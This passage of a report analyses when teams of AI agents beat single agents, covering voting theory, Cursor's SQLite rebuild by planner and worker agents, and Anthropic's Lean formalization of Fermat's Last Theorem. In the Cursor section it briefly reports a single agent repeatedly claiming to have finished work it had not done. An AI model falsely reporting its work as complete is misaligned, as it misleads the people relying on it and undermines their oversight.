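| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

Handing over every five steps does better because the team makes fewer handoffs and still keeps its contexts short. The best interval in this example is between four and five steps.

They then ran a real version with the same open model. From measurements of single agents and handoffs, they predicted that a team whose agents took five steps each would start to beat a single agent at a depth of 10. The team won at depths of 20, 50 and 100, with success rates within 9 points of the prediction. They tested only one model on one task, and no depth shallow enough to observe the crossover. Still, they made the prediction from separate measurements, so its success is more convincing than a curve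 fitted afterward.

The result is stronger evidence for fresh contexts than for teams. A single agent that summarizes its work and clears its history has the same handoff overhead and gets the same benefit. This fits Moonshot's BrowseComp results, where letting a single agent discard its history achieved most of the swarm's gain.

### When a vote is better than the voters

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* studies teams whose members answer the same yes-or-no question. In its main case, the agents form a tree. Groups of b agents vote, each group sends its majority answer upward, and groups of b such answers vote again until one remains. The theory uses these quantities:

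| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Bias, or how far accuracy is above chance: accuracy = (1 + μ) / 2 |
| β | How quickly a single agent's bias grows with its compute x, in proportion to x^β |
| γ(m) | The share of an answer's bias that survives a message of m tokens |
| ρ | The correlation between errors within a voting group |
| W | The most tokens that one agent can read |
| B | The total budget |

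An agent that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2. If the reader misunderstands 20% of messages, γ is 0.6. To represent shared errors, the theory assumes that with probability ρ everyone in a group gives the same answer, and otherwise they answer independently. One round of voting then turns a bias of μ into

ρ · γμ + (1 − ρ) · f(γμ)

where f gives the bias of a majority of b independent votes. For small biases, each round multiplies μ by roughly

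α = γ × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × f′(0)]

The slope f′(0) is 1.875 for groups of five and 2.71 for groups of eleven. If α is above 1, accuracy rises with every layer until it levels off, but if α is 1 or less, accuracy falls toward 50% however many agents the team adds. The "phase transition" in the title is this sudden change at α = 1.

Here is the calculation for agents that are each right 60% of the time and vote in groups of five:

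| Agents | Independent errors, perfect messages | ρ = 0.5, perfect messages | Independent errors, 20% misread | ρ = 0.5, 20% misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 64.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| 25 | 81.3% | 69.6% | 62.4% | 57.4% |
| 125 | 95.2% | 76.4% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| Value of α | 1.88 | 1.44 | 1.13 | 0.86 |

Correlated errors slow the improvement, and misread messages slow it even more. Only the two together make a team worse than its members. With 20% of messages misread, groups of five collapse once the correlation between errors (ρ) exceeds about 0.24, while groups of eleven collapse only above about 0.61.

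Limited context restricts the size of the groups. If an agent's window holds 1,000 tokens, five messages can have 200 tokens each, but eleven can have only about 90, and shorter messages are probably less reliable. Adding layers lets a team grow beyond what one agent can read, but each layer adds another round of messages.

The second column of results is too optimistic for real agents. It reaches 100% because the theory assumes that errors shared within one group are unrelated to errors in other groups. If all the agents run on the same model, they probably share errors across the whole tree. In a single large vote with ρ = 0.5, all the agents give the same answer half the time and are right in 60% of those cases, so even with unlimited agents and perfect messages, the vote can't exceed 80% accuracy.

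The paper checks its boundary with simulated votes, and the results agree with the formulas. The simulations use no language models, so they confirm the algebra but not the assumptions.

### How often models make the same mistakes

By a standard formula given in *Odds Law* (2026), n voters whose errors have a correlation of r are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. The paper points out that even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand voters worth only about ten. Measured correlations between errors are high. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models make rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

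Different models can still make the same mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models that were each about 82% accurate. Their majority vote scored below the roughly 91% expected if their errors had been independent. The errors of the most correlated pair had a correlation of 0.689.

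Voting can still help when agents share errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used 174,384 votes from 28 models to study how many approvals a committee should require. Choosing that number according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced losses by 12.9% compared with always using a simple majority, even though the calculation treated errors as independent.

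Discussion can make shared errors more common. In an experiment with five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, *PACE* found that debates ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 2.4% when the copies answered independently. At equal tokens, debate scored 1.5 points below a simple vote, a difference within the margin of error. A layered design called mixture-of-agents, in which agents rewrite one another's answers, scored 7.2 points below the vote.

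Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the opposite on the same exam with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With comparable compute, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. They measured compute as estimated processing time, not tokens, and compared the best of many configurations on a sample of 1,000 questions, so gaps of one to three points could be luck. Another possibility is that larger models are better at recognizing a good argument from another agent. Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because they differ in both model size and how they measure compute.

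### Beating a single agent with the same budget

A team can improve on its members and still be a waste of money, because one agent could have used the whole budget. In the phase-transition theory, a team's bias initially grows in proportion to N^s, where N is the number of agents at the bottom of the tree and

s = log α / log b

A single agent's bias grows in proportion to B^β, so the team can gain an advantage as the budget grows only if s is larger than β. In the example with groups of five, s is 0.39 with independent errors and perfect messages, 0.23 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.07 when errors are independent but the reader misunderstands 20% of messages. If β were 0.3, only the team with independent errors and perfect messages could beat a single agent.

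The theory also includes a proof that s can't exceed 0.5. This limit is familiar from statistics, where the signal in independent votes grows with the number of votes and the noise grows with the square root of that number. If doubling a single agent's budget raises its bias by more than about 41%, the agent improves faster with budget than any team of this kind can.

When a team is worthwhile, the theory also gives the number of tokens each voter should spend on its own reasoning:

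x = β / (s − β) × 2mb / (b − 1)

With 100-token messages, groups of five, β = 0.3 and s = 0.39, this is about 830 tokens. The closer s is to β, the more each agent should think and the fewer agents the team should have. The formula applies only while accuracy is near chance, and the paper doesn't measure β or γ for real agents. The formula is more useful for identifying what limits a team than for choosing its size.

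### Common ground and missing costs

Both accounts hold that a single agent with all the information, and no difficulty using it, can't do worse than a team that works from summaries. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* proves this with the same inequality as Tran and Kiela. The two differ on why a team might still win. Tran and Kiela's reason is that the single agent uses its context badly. In the phase-transition theory, the reason is that context windows are too small, and this is the only reason teams need layers. An agent in that theory may misread a message, but it doesn't read any worse as its context fills up.

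An experiment in *PACE* shows how much accuracy a team can lose when information is divided among its agents. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw evidence that favored a wrong candidate, and each also had private evidence for the right one. After a debate that used 23,604 tokens, they were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A single call to the same model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. The model was small and the task was designed to mislead, so this result is close to a worst case.

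Neither account covers tools. A web search or software test adds information that wasn't in the context, so a worker's report can contain facts the orchestrator lacks. The inequality still holds, because a single agent could run the same search and add the results to its own context. But those results take up space and make the context harder to use. Kim and colleagues' finance tasks, where teams gained the most, involved this kind of research.

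The accounts also leave out much of what agents read. A limit on thinking tokens, like one on completion tokens, excludes everything an agent reads. The phase-transition theory counts the reading of messages but not the rereading of a growing history.

Tran and Kiela also did not test long tasks. Their largest budget was 10,000 tokens, while the single agent in Anthropic's Opus 5 tests had 10 million. Neither account includes the benefit of finishing sooner, although a user in a hurry might accept a slightly worse answer from agents that work in parallel.

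## Planner and worker agents that write software

In July 2026 the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, reported on a job far longer than any in Tran and Kiela's study. It asked teams of agents to rebuild SQLite, a database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual, but no source code, test suite, working copy or internet access. Each run used between 2.6 billion and 14.7 billion tokens.

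In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin makes two comparisons, neither of which includes an agent working alone. The first compares a new version of Cursor's harness with an older one, using the same models and the same amount of time. The second compares the costs of different combinations of planning and coding models.

### A tree of planners and workers

Cursor's planners are orchestrators that can pass part of their task to other planners. They make the design decisions and divide up the work, but leave all the coding to workers, which do no planning. For a database, the top planner might give storage to one planner and the query language to another. The query-language planner might then create separate workers for sorting, joins and date functions. The worker on date functions needs the manual's pages on dates and a description of the code it has to connect to, but nothing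 about storage.

Lin argues that a single agent on a long job must keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its context, and ends up neglecting one of them. In the tree of planners and workers, each agent's context covers only its own level. Lin suspects this separation matters more than working in parallel.

Short contexts are also cheaper to reread. In the hypothetical coding job from earlier, one agent taking 200 steps cost $13.62, while four agents taking 50 steps each would cost $8.04 in total. The split saves money only if planning, reports and mistakes add less than $5.58.

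### Locks, bottlenecks and duplicate designs

Cursor adopted its tree of agents after several other arrangements failed. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes an earlier project to build a web browser. A single Claude Opus 4.5 agent lost track of the work and repeatedly said it had finished. Cursor then tried a group of agents with equal roles, which claimed tasks in a shared file and locked the file while using it. The agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as one to three. They also chose small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

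Putting one agent in charge helped at first. But that agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was done, and it began stopping at random and doing the workers' tasks itself. The tree of planners addressed this overload.

Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and accepted a small, steady rate of errors.

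Integration is slow in small teams too. In tests on CooperBench (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work together, the lead agent kept working for a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds after its partner had finished, about half of the total time. Across 652 tasks, teams passed 60% and single agents passed 56%, but teams were faster on only 37%. Teammates' changes conflicted on 504 tasks. When the changes merged cleanly, teams were about as fast as single agents.

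Without an integrator, the old version of Cursor's system had a different problem on SQLite. The table compares the old and new versions with xAI's Grok 4.5 in every role. A commit is a saved change to the shared code, a merge conflict occurs when two changes to the same file clash, and a crate is a Rust package, roughly one component of the program.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
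| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates | 54 | 9 |

The 54 crates included three packages for SQL, the database's query language, because planners had unknowingly built the same component more than once. Planners that knew about each other sometimes edited the same files, each undoing the other's changes. Workers overwrote one another's code or abandoned their own. Cursor paused the run before the two-hour mark.

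The new version has a fix for each of these problems. No two planners may decide the same design question, and planners record their decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it acts only when changes clash, so most work doesn't wait for it. Workers can flag a file that has grown too large, which blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it up. Several reviewers check the work, some with a worker's full history and others with only the code.

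Cursor introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Lin suspects the reviews were a major factor. Cursor also built its own version control system, which can handle about 1,000 commits per second, but commit speed clearly didn't make the difference on SQLite, because the new Grok team made only about 1,000 commits in two hours.

Cursor graded the databases with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of queries with known answers. The agents weren't told about it. After four hours, the new version's teams passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and the old version's between 11% and 77%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both versions eventually passed the whole suite, but the old version's database had 64,305 lines of code and the new version's had 9,908.

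This is good evidence that coordination matters a lot in large teams, since the models and time were the same. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly find that a team's layout affects speed, cost and quality about as much as its model does. They tried ten layouts on ten projects in 100 runs, so they probably ran most combinations only once.

### What each mix of models cost

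Cursor tested four combinations of planner and worker in full. It also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own" but graded those runs only informally. "On their own" seems to mean that one model filled every role, because Lin also describes the team of GPT-5.5 planners and workers as GPT-5.5 alone. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive model. Some of the totals come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, and each planner cost is the total minus the workers' cost. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

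| Planner | Workers | Planner cost | Worker cost | Total cost | Total tokens | Score at four hours | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 | 2.6 billion | 73–85% | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | – | – | $1,928 | – | 80% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | under $928 | over $1,306 | $2,234 | – | 73–85% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | – | – | $5,153 | – | – | informal |
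| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 | 14.7 billion | 73–85% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | – | – | $20,057 | – | – | informal |

The fairest test of cheap workers keeps the same planner and changes only the workers. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by 74%, and replacing Fable workers with Composer cut it by 89%. These comparisons rely on the two runs that Cursor graded only informally, so it is unclear whether quality was equal.

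All four fully graded teams reached 100%. Among those, the Opus and Composer team cost 87% less than the GPT-5.5 team, but the two teams had different planners as well as different workers. The team that used Grok 4.5 in every role cost less than the Fable and Composer team, so one fairly cheap model in every role may work about as well as a strong planner with cheap workers.

Model prices seem to explain only part of the gap between the bills for the GPT-5.5 workers ($9,373) and the Composer workers in the Opus team ($411), although The Decoder attributes the gap almost entirely to them. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so, given The Decoder's token totals, the GPT-5.5 workers must have used roughly four to eight times as many tokens as the Composer workers. The difference in price per token therefore accounts for a factor of only about three to six in the 23-fold gap.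 The Composer workers may have used fewer tokens because the Opus planner gave clearer instructions, or the run may have been lucky. Cursor reports one run per combination, and Bai and colleagues found that token use on the same task could vary by a factor of up to thirty.

The planner also affects how much the workers cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but the Fable planner cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. Its workers used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus, and the whole run cost 67% more. Using fewer tokens on planning may have left more for the workers to figure out.

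The quality results call for caution for other reasons too. The test can't separate the teams once they all score 100%, and it checks query answers but not speed or crash recovery. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Cursor had also planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it after its runs got out of control, so the table leaves out a strong model that the harness handled badly. *Cursor Agent Swarms* (2026) points out that few projects have a test suite as thorough as SQLite's. A company using cheap workers on ordinary software would find it much harder to tell whether quality had dropped.

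### Single agents on the same kind of job

If Lin is right that small contexts matter more than parallel work, a single agent should be able to get much of the benefit by building one component at a time, writing down its design decisions and clearing its history before starting the next. Giving such an agent the SQLite manual and $1,339 would have tested this. If it also reached 100%, the tree's main benefit would be saving time.

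*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on smaller jobs. Its main benchmark has 200 programs, from simple command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The agents get a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the new programs pass.

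@IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that, with minimal instructions, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 52.1% and a team of Sol agents scored 61.8%. Instructions to plan, implement and then verify raised the single agent to 57.7% and the team to 63.1%. Better instructions therefore gained the single agent 5.6 points at little expense, and using a team added another 5.4 points at several times the cost. Teams took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as single agents.

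Samway and colleagues then restricted the workers to one stage of the job, and the orchestrator did the rest. The table shows teams in which a Sol orchestrator keeps working while its workers run. Luna is the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

| Work given to workers | Workers' model | Score | Gain over single agent | Cost of all 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | Sol | 63.2% | +5.5 | $510 |
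| Planning only | Sol | 63.6% | +5.9 | $249 |
| Planning only, 16 workers | Luna | 61.8% | +4.1 | $155 |

Planning here includes running the original program to learn what it does. Each planning worker ran it about seven times regardless of team size, so more workers gave the orchestrator more information. Scores kept rising up to 16 planning workers. Scores stopped rising beyond four workers when the workers wrote or verified code, partly because extra workers spread the code over more files for the orchestrator to combine.

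But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored below a single Sol agent and cost more. This seems to contradict Cursor's result, where cheap workers wrote all the code. Cursor's worker, Composer 2.5, may simply be much stronger than Luna. The Decoder puts it level with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. Kim and colleagues' web-browsing teams also seemed to benefit more from strong workers than from a strong orchestrator. Cursor's teams also had reviewers and many hours to correct mistakes, which could make up for weaker code.

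The tasks also differ. Cursor's planners had a detailed manual, while the agents in Samway and colleagues' study had to discover much of a program's behavior. On a second benchmark, which supplies the files, function outlines and tests in advance, workers were most useful writing code in eight of ten team setups. That fits the idea that workers help most with the part of the job that is hardest to finish. The evidence is weak, though, because single agents already passed every test on 12 of that benchmark's 16 tasks.

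Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the budgets of the team and the single agent. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, so the team's gain could shrink if the single agent thought longer or made several attempts for the same money. Their results are more useful for deciding where to put workers than whether to have a team.

On 155 TeamBench tasks, teams with separate agents for planning, coding and checking scored an average of 0.5 points higher than single agents, a difference small enough to be chance. Teams gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where single agents scored lowest and lost points on the fifth where single agents scored highest. Some of that pattern may be luck, since sorting tasks by the single agent's measured score creates the same bias that Yang and Shi found in tests of the 45% rule.

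### Small gains on web apps

Teams of coding agents tested by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, used 1.8 to 5.1 times the resources of single agents, according to Playtech.ro's *Mai multe plăci video și mai multe tokenuri nu înseamnă automat AI*. The teams finished faster, but their work was only slightly better. The article relays a VentureBeat report and doesn't specify whether the resources are tokens or money.

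The test was Vibe Code Bench, in which agents build web applications from 100 written specifications. Another agent then tries out each application in a browser, and the score is the share of features that work (Krishnan, 2025, *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*). The standard benchmark limits each run to five hours but sets no limit on tokens or turns. A time limit suits teams, because five agents working in parallel can do up to 25 hours of work in those five hours.

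A team of agents that costs 1.8 times as much as a single agent must complete 1.8 times as many features to match the single agent's cost per working feature. That is impossible if the single agent already completes more than 56% of the features. A developer might still pay extra for the time a team saves.

### An optimum near eight agents

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) look for the best number of agents for building web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. Wu and colleagues ran teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight tasks, such as building an online shop and a library system, using a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. They report that teams of about eight agents worked best, though six was best for a movie-ticket system.

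That optimum is the team size with the fewest tokens per agent:

tokens per agent = total tokens / number of agents

The total rose with every increase in team size. An average can fall while the total rises if each new agent adds less than the current average.

Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of planning whatever the size of the team, each agent uses 20,000 tokens for its own work, and coordination takes 1,000 tokens times the square of the number of agents. These invented figures also give an optimum of eight:

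| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 36,000 |
| 16 | 640,000 | 40,000 |
| 32 | 1,728,000 | 54,000 |

Up to eight agents, the average falls because more agents share the fixed cost of planning. After that, coordination costs outweigh the benefit. If F is the fixed cost and c the coordination coefficient, the lowest average comes at

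n = √(F / c)

which here is √(64,000 / 1,000) = 8. A project with more planning would have a higher "optimum," even though every team would cost more.

A low cost per agent has little value in itself, unlike a low cost per car in a factory, because agents are an input to a software project rather than its product. If all the teams in the table build the same application, the single agent is the cheapest by far. Eight agents would be a good choice only if they built a better application or finished much sooner, and Wu and colleagues don't report quality or time for each team size.

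They do report both for their own team design, which has a coordinator and specialist agents. On five applications, it completed an average of 85.7% of the required functions, against 82.0% for Claude Code, using nearly the same number of tokens but 34% more time. Two applications account for most of the 3.7-point gain. The token counts are also suspect. For one application, the reported total for each system is 1,174 tokens, but Claude Code produced 1,070 lines of working code, which would be barely one token per line.

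## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized by 1,000 agents

Wu and colleagues estimated the best team size at about eight agents, and Kim and colleagues predicted a ceiling of three or four. In November 2026, Anthropic published a run in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents had written the first such proof in August, in 11 days. The larger team used about a third as many completion tokens, but it also used a newer model and benefited considerably from the August proof.

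The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof, the first correct one, in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Both teams wrote in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Wiles could skip obvious steps and cite earlier results, but a Lean proof has to spell out everything that nobody has already formalized.

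### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic made several unsuccessful attempts before the August run. The agents proved some results early on, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform Anthropic used next. Excluding generated boilerplate, about 7% of the lines in the final proof came from these failed attempts.

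*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why sharing a proof's files among many agents works poorly. Lean lets an author mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder, so a team could put the whole proof in shared files and have each agent fill some of the gaps. But when an agent changes one file, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it, which is slow in a large project. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other's work, as Cursor's agents did on SQLite. One person or agent could merge all the changes in turn, but then everyone would have to wait for their changes to be merged.

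Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, and nobody can change a statement after posting it. An agent can prove a statement by assuming other, unproved statements. Chen and colleagues call this kind of proof a proof-sketch. The assumptions become new tasks for other agents, and once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the original statement as proved.

One example on the platform is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. It concerns cubes of any dimension n, which have 2^n corners. Any set of 2^(n−1) + 1 corners must include one with edges to at least √n others in the set. On an ordinary cube, for example, any five of the eight corners include one joined to at least two of the others. The proof-sketch derives the general result from four smaller statements about matrices and their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain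 directions:

- A particular matrix with 2^n rows has only two eigenvalues, √n and −√n, and each occurs 2^(n−1) times.
- The nonzero entries of that matrix show which corners share an edge.
- Deleting matching rows and columns can lower the largest eigenvalues only within certain limits.
- In any network, some point has at least as many links as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes it.

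Choosing 2^(n−1) + 1 corners means deleting the other 2^(n−1) − 1 rows, which is one too few to remove every copy of the eigenvalue √n. The largest eigenvalue is therefore still at least √n, so some corner has at least √n links. An agent can prove the third statement without any information about cubes or loading the file that will use it.

The links between statements form a shared tree, with the main theorem at the top. An agent that has lost its earlier context can look up what remains to be proved. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing result before proving their own. Sharing the tree also lets agents correct each other. When one agent based part of the Sensitivity proof on a false statement, a second agent disproved the statement. The first then added the missing condition, and the corrected version completed that part of the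 proof.

The successful Fermat run began on August 7. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. The agents wrote the statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. This caught several false statements early, on which the team could otherwise have spent any number of tokens without finding a proof. Humans supplied the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities.

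It is uncertain how much of this success was due to Prove2Me. Anthropic's agents failed without it and succeeded with it, which is decent evidence that it helped, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own results. On their platform, six agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for a textbook in 13 days, using about $400 of subscriptions. An earlier project with a central code base used 30,000 agents and spent about $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook. But the six agents used stronger models as well as a different harness, and a flat subscription price isn't comparable to a metered bill.

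### One orchestrator and 999 workers

The November run replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools, and no researcher directed it. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean, and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics formalized in Lean. Anthropic had first put a whole team on one machine, but more than half of its 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The agents had no internet access, and automated monitors checked their actions.

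Each agent worked on its own branch of the project and submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A database can handle many agents writing at once, and if two agents try to claim the same task, it can accept the first claim and reject the second. Cursor's early agents, by contrast, shared a task file and delayed each other by locking it.

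The team started with 60 statements to prove, the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. Anthropic also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions used in the statements, and 47 lemmas, or supporting results, that the August team had already proved. The orchestrator was prompted to divide and assign the work, and the workers were prompted to expect tasks from it. The agents had to work out the rest of the organization themselves. During the run, the harness sent the orchestrator 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

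A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how workers were allocated during the run. In the first ten minutes, the orchestrator created five database tables, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It assigned 16 or 17 workers to each statement, an even split of 999 workers over 60 statements. An even split is a sensible start when it isn't yet clear which statements are hard.

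After about 27 minutes, the workers had proved three statements and judged 47 too difficult for the time available. The orchestrator shelved those 47 and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, almost 100 workers per statement. They proved all ten in about 70 minutes, and the team then returned to the 47 it had shelved.

From then on, the workers gradually took control, creating subtasks and claiming them without waiting for instructions. A team this large could hardly work any other way. If the orchestrator took one minute to write each assignment, giving every worker a single task would take nearly 17 hours. A worker that has already tried to prove a statement can probably also choose better than the orchestrator where to split it.

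The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument starts from. It connects certain symmetries of equations to functions called modular forms. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing this part at less than 1%. When nearly everything else was done, the orchestrator sent about 750 workers to it. They built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, splitting any piece that was too large into parts they could prove in parallel. If the orchestrator had assigned every subtask itself, at a minute each, that alone would have taken 40 hours. The workers finished the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the complete proof 18 minutes later.

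The orchestrator still decided how many workers to assign to the largest remaining theorem, but the workers decided how to divide it. In Cursor's tree, by contrast, only planners could divide a task.

The agents overestimated the difficulty in both runs. On the morning of the fifth day in August, they allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, another result the proof needs, and finished it that evening. In November, the 47 shelved statements included Langlands–Tunnell and Fermat's Last Theorem itself, and the team proved both in just over a day. The estimates helped the agents decide what to do first, but would have been a poor reason to give up.

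The team might have finished sooner if more workers had started on Langlands–Tunnell earlier, because when tasks run in parallel, the longest one sets the finishing time.

### Agent-hours and tokens

The table compares the two runs. It assumes 50 agents for the August run, because Anthropic says only that there were "dozens". It also assumes that every agent ran from start to finish, that 11 days means 264 hours, and that the November team used exactly a third of the tokens and wrote exactly a seventh of the lines. The last row uses $40 per million completion tokens for both runs, the price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

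| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 (assumed) | 1,000 |
| Elapsed hours | 264 | 28.7 |
| Agent-hours | 13,200 | 28,700 |
| Completion tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens per agent-hour | 455,000 | 70,000 |
| Tokens per hour, whole team | 23 million | 70 million |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million |
| Tokens per line | 460 | 1,080 |
| Cost of completion tokens | $240,000 | $80,000 |

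The number of agent-hours used in August is very uncertain. A team of 24 agents would have used about 6,300 agent-hours, at 947,000 tokens per agent-hour, and a team of 100 would have used about 26,400, at 227,000 tokens per agent-hour. Anywhere in that range, the November team used more agent-hours, and each of its agents wrote much less per hour.

If only 50 agents had been running in August, each would have written 126 tokens per second without a break for 11 days. That is fast for a large model, even before allowing for time spent waiting for Lean, so more than 50 were probably running, perhaps because some agents started helpers.

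The comparison of whole teams doesn't depend on the number of agents. The November run was 9.2 times as fast as the August run because it needed a third as many tokens and wrote about 3.1 times as many per hour. If the August team had 50 agents, a twentyfold increase in agents only tripled the number of tokens written per hour.

November's agents averaged about 19 tokens per second, so they probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, other agents or work to do. A waiting agent uses no tokens, though its virtual machine still costs money, so agent-hours are a poor guide to the total cost.

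The November team saved tokens by writing a much shorter proof, although it used more than twice as many tokens per line. Some of the difference may be boilerplate, which made up about 2.5 million of the August lines.

The table leaves out the cost of what the agents read. Reading made up most of the cost in the coding sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, so the full bills could be several times higher.

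### The November team's head start

The August agents ran on an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the November agents ran on an early version of Fable 5.2. The larger team therefore can't be credited with the whole improvement.

The supplied statements and lemmas saved the November team work. In August, the agents had to choose their own definitions and intermediate statements, and some of their choices turned out to be of no use. For example, one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until another noticed that the lemma's proof depended on a theorem with an estimate of months. A single lemma can depend on a long chain of earlier results, so 47 lemmas can represent a lot of work even though the number is small next to 29,511 theorems.

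The November agents also had a route known to work, because the August team had already proved the theorem by the same classical argument. The November milestones were therefore unlikely to contain a false statement or a definition that failed several days later. The August team had some help too, including 106 files adapted from two earlier formalization projects and a researcher who occasionally set priorities.

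To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to give teams of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model, statements, lemmas and token budget. The November run does show that 1,000 agents can finish a difficult shared task without coordination problems overwhelming them.

### Why the team could be so large

Wiles's argument appears to be a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, which should make it hard to divide among agents. Any numbers that satisfied Fermat's equation would define an unusual curve, called a Frey curve. Wiles showed that such a curve must correspond to a modular form. Kenneth Ribet's theorem implies that it would then also correspond to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so the numbers can't exist either.

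But the agents don't have to prove these steps in order. One agent can derive the contradiction from the statements of Wiles's and Ribet's theorems while others are still proving those theorems. This works because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what other agents may rely on, and it stays the same however the theorem is proved. In Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, by contrast, an agent can't craft with blocks that nobody has made yet.

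Exact checking keeps mistakes from accumulating as the number of subtasks grows. If each of the 2,418 Langlands–Tunnell subtasks had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that all were correct would be 0.999^2,418, or about 9%. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the worker has to try again before anyone can build on the result.

It also makes extra attempts more useful. If each agent has a chance p of proving a statement, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

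1 − (1 − p)^n

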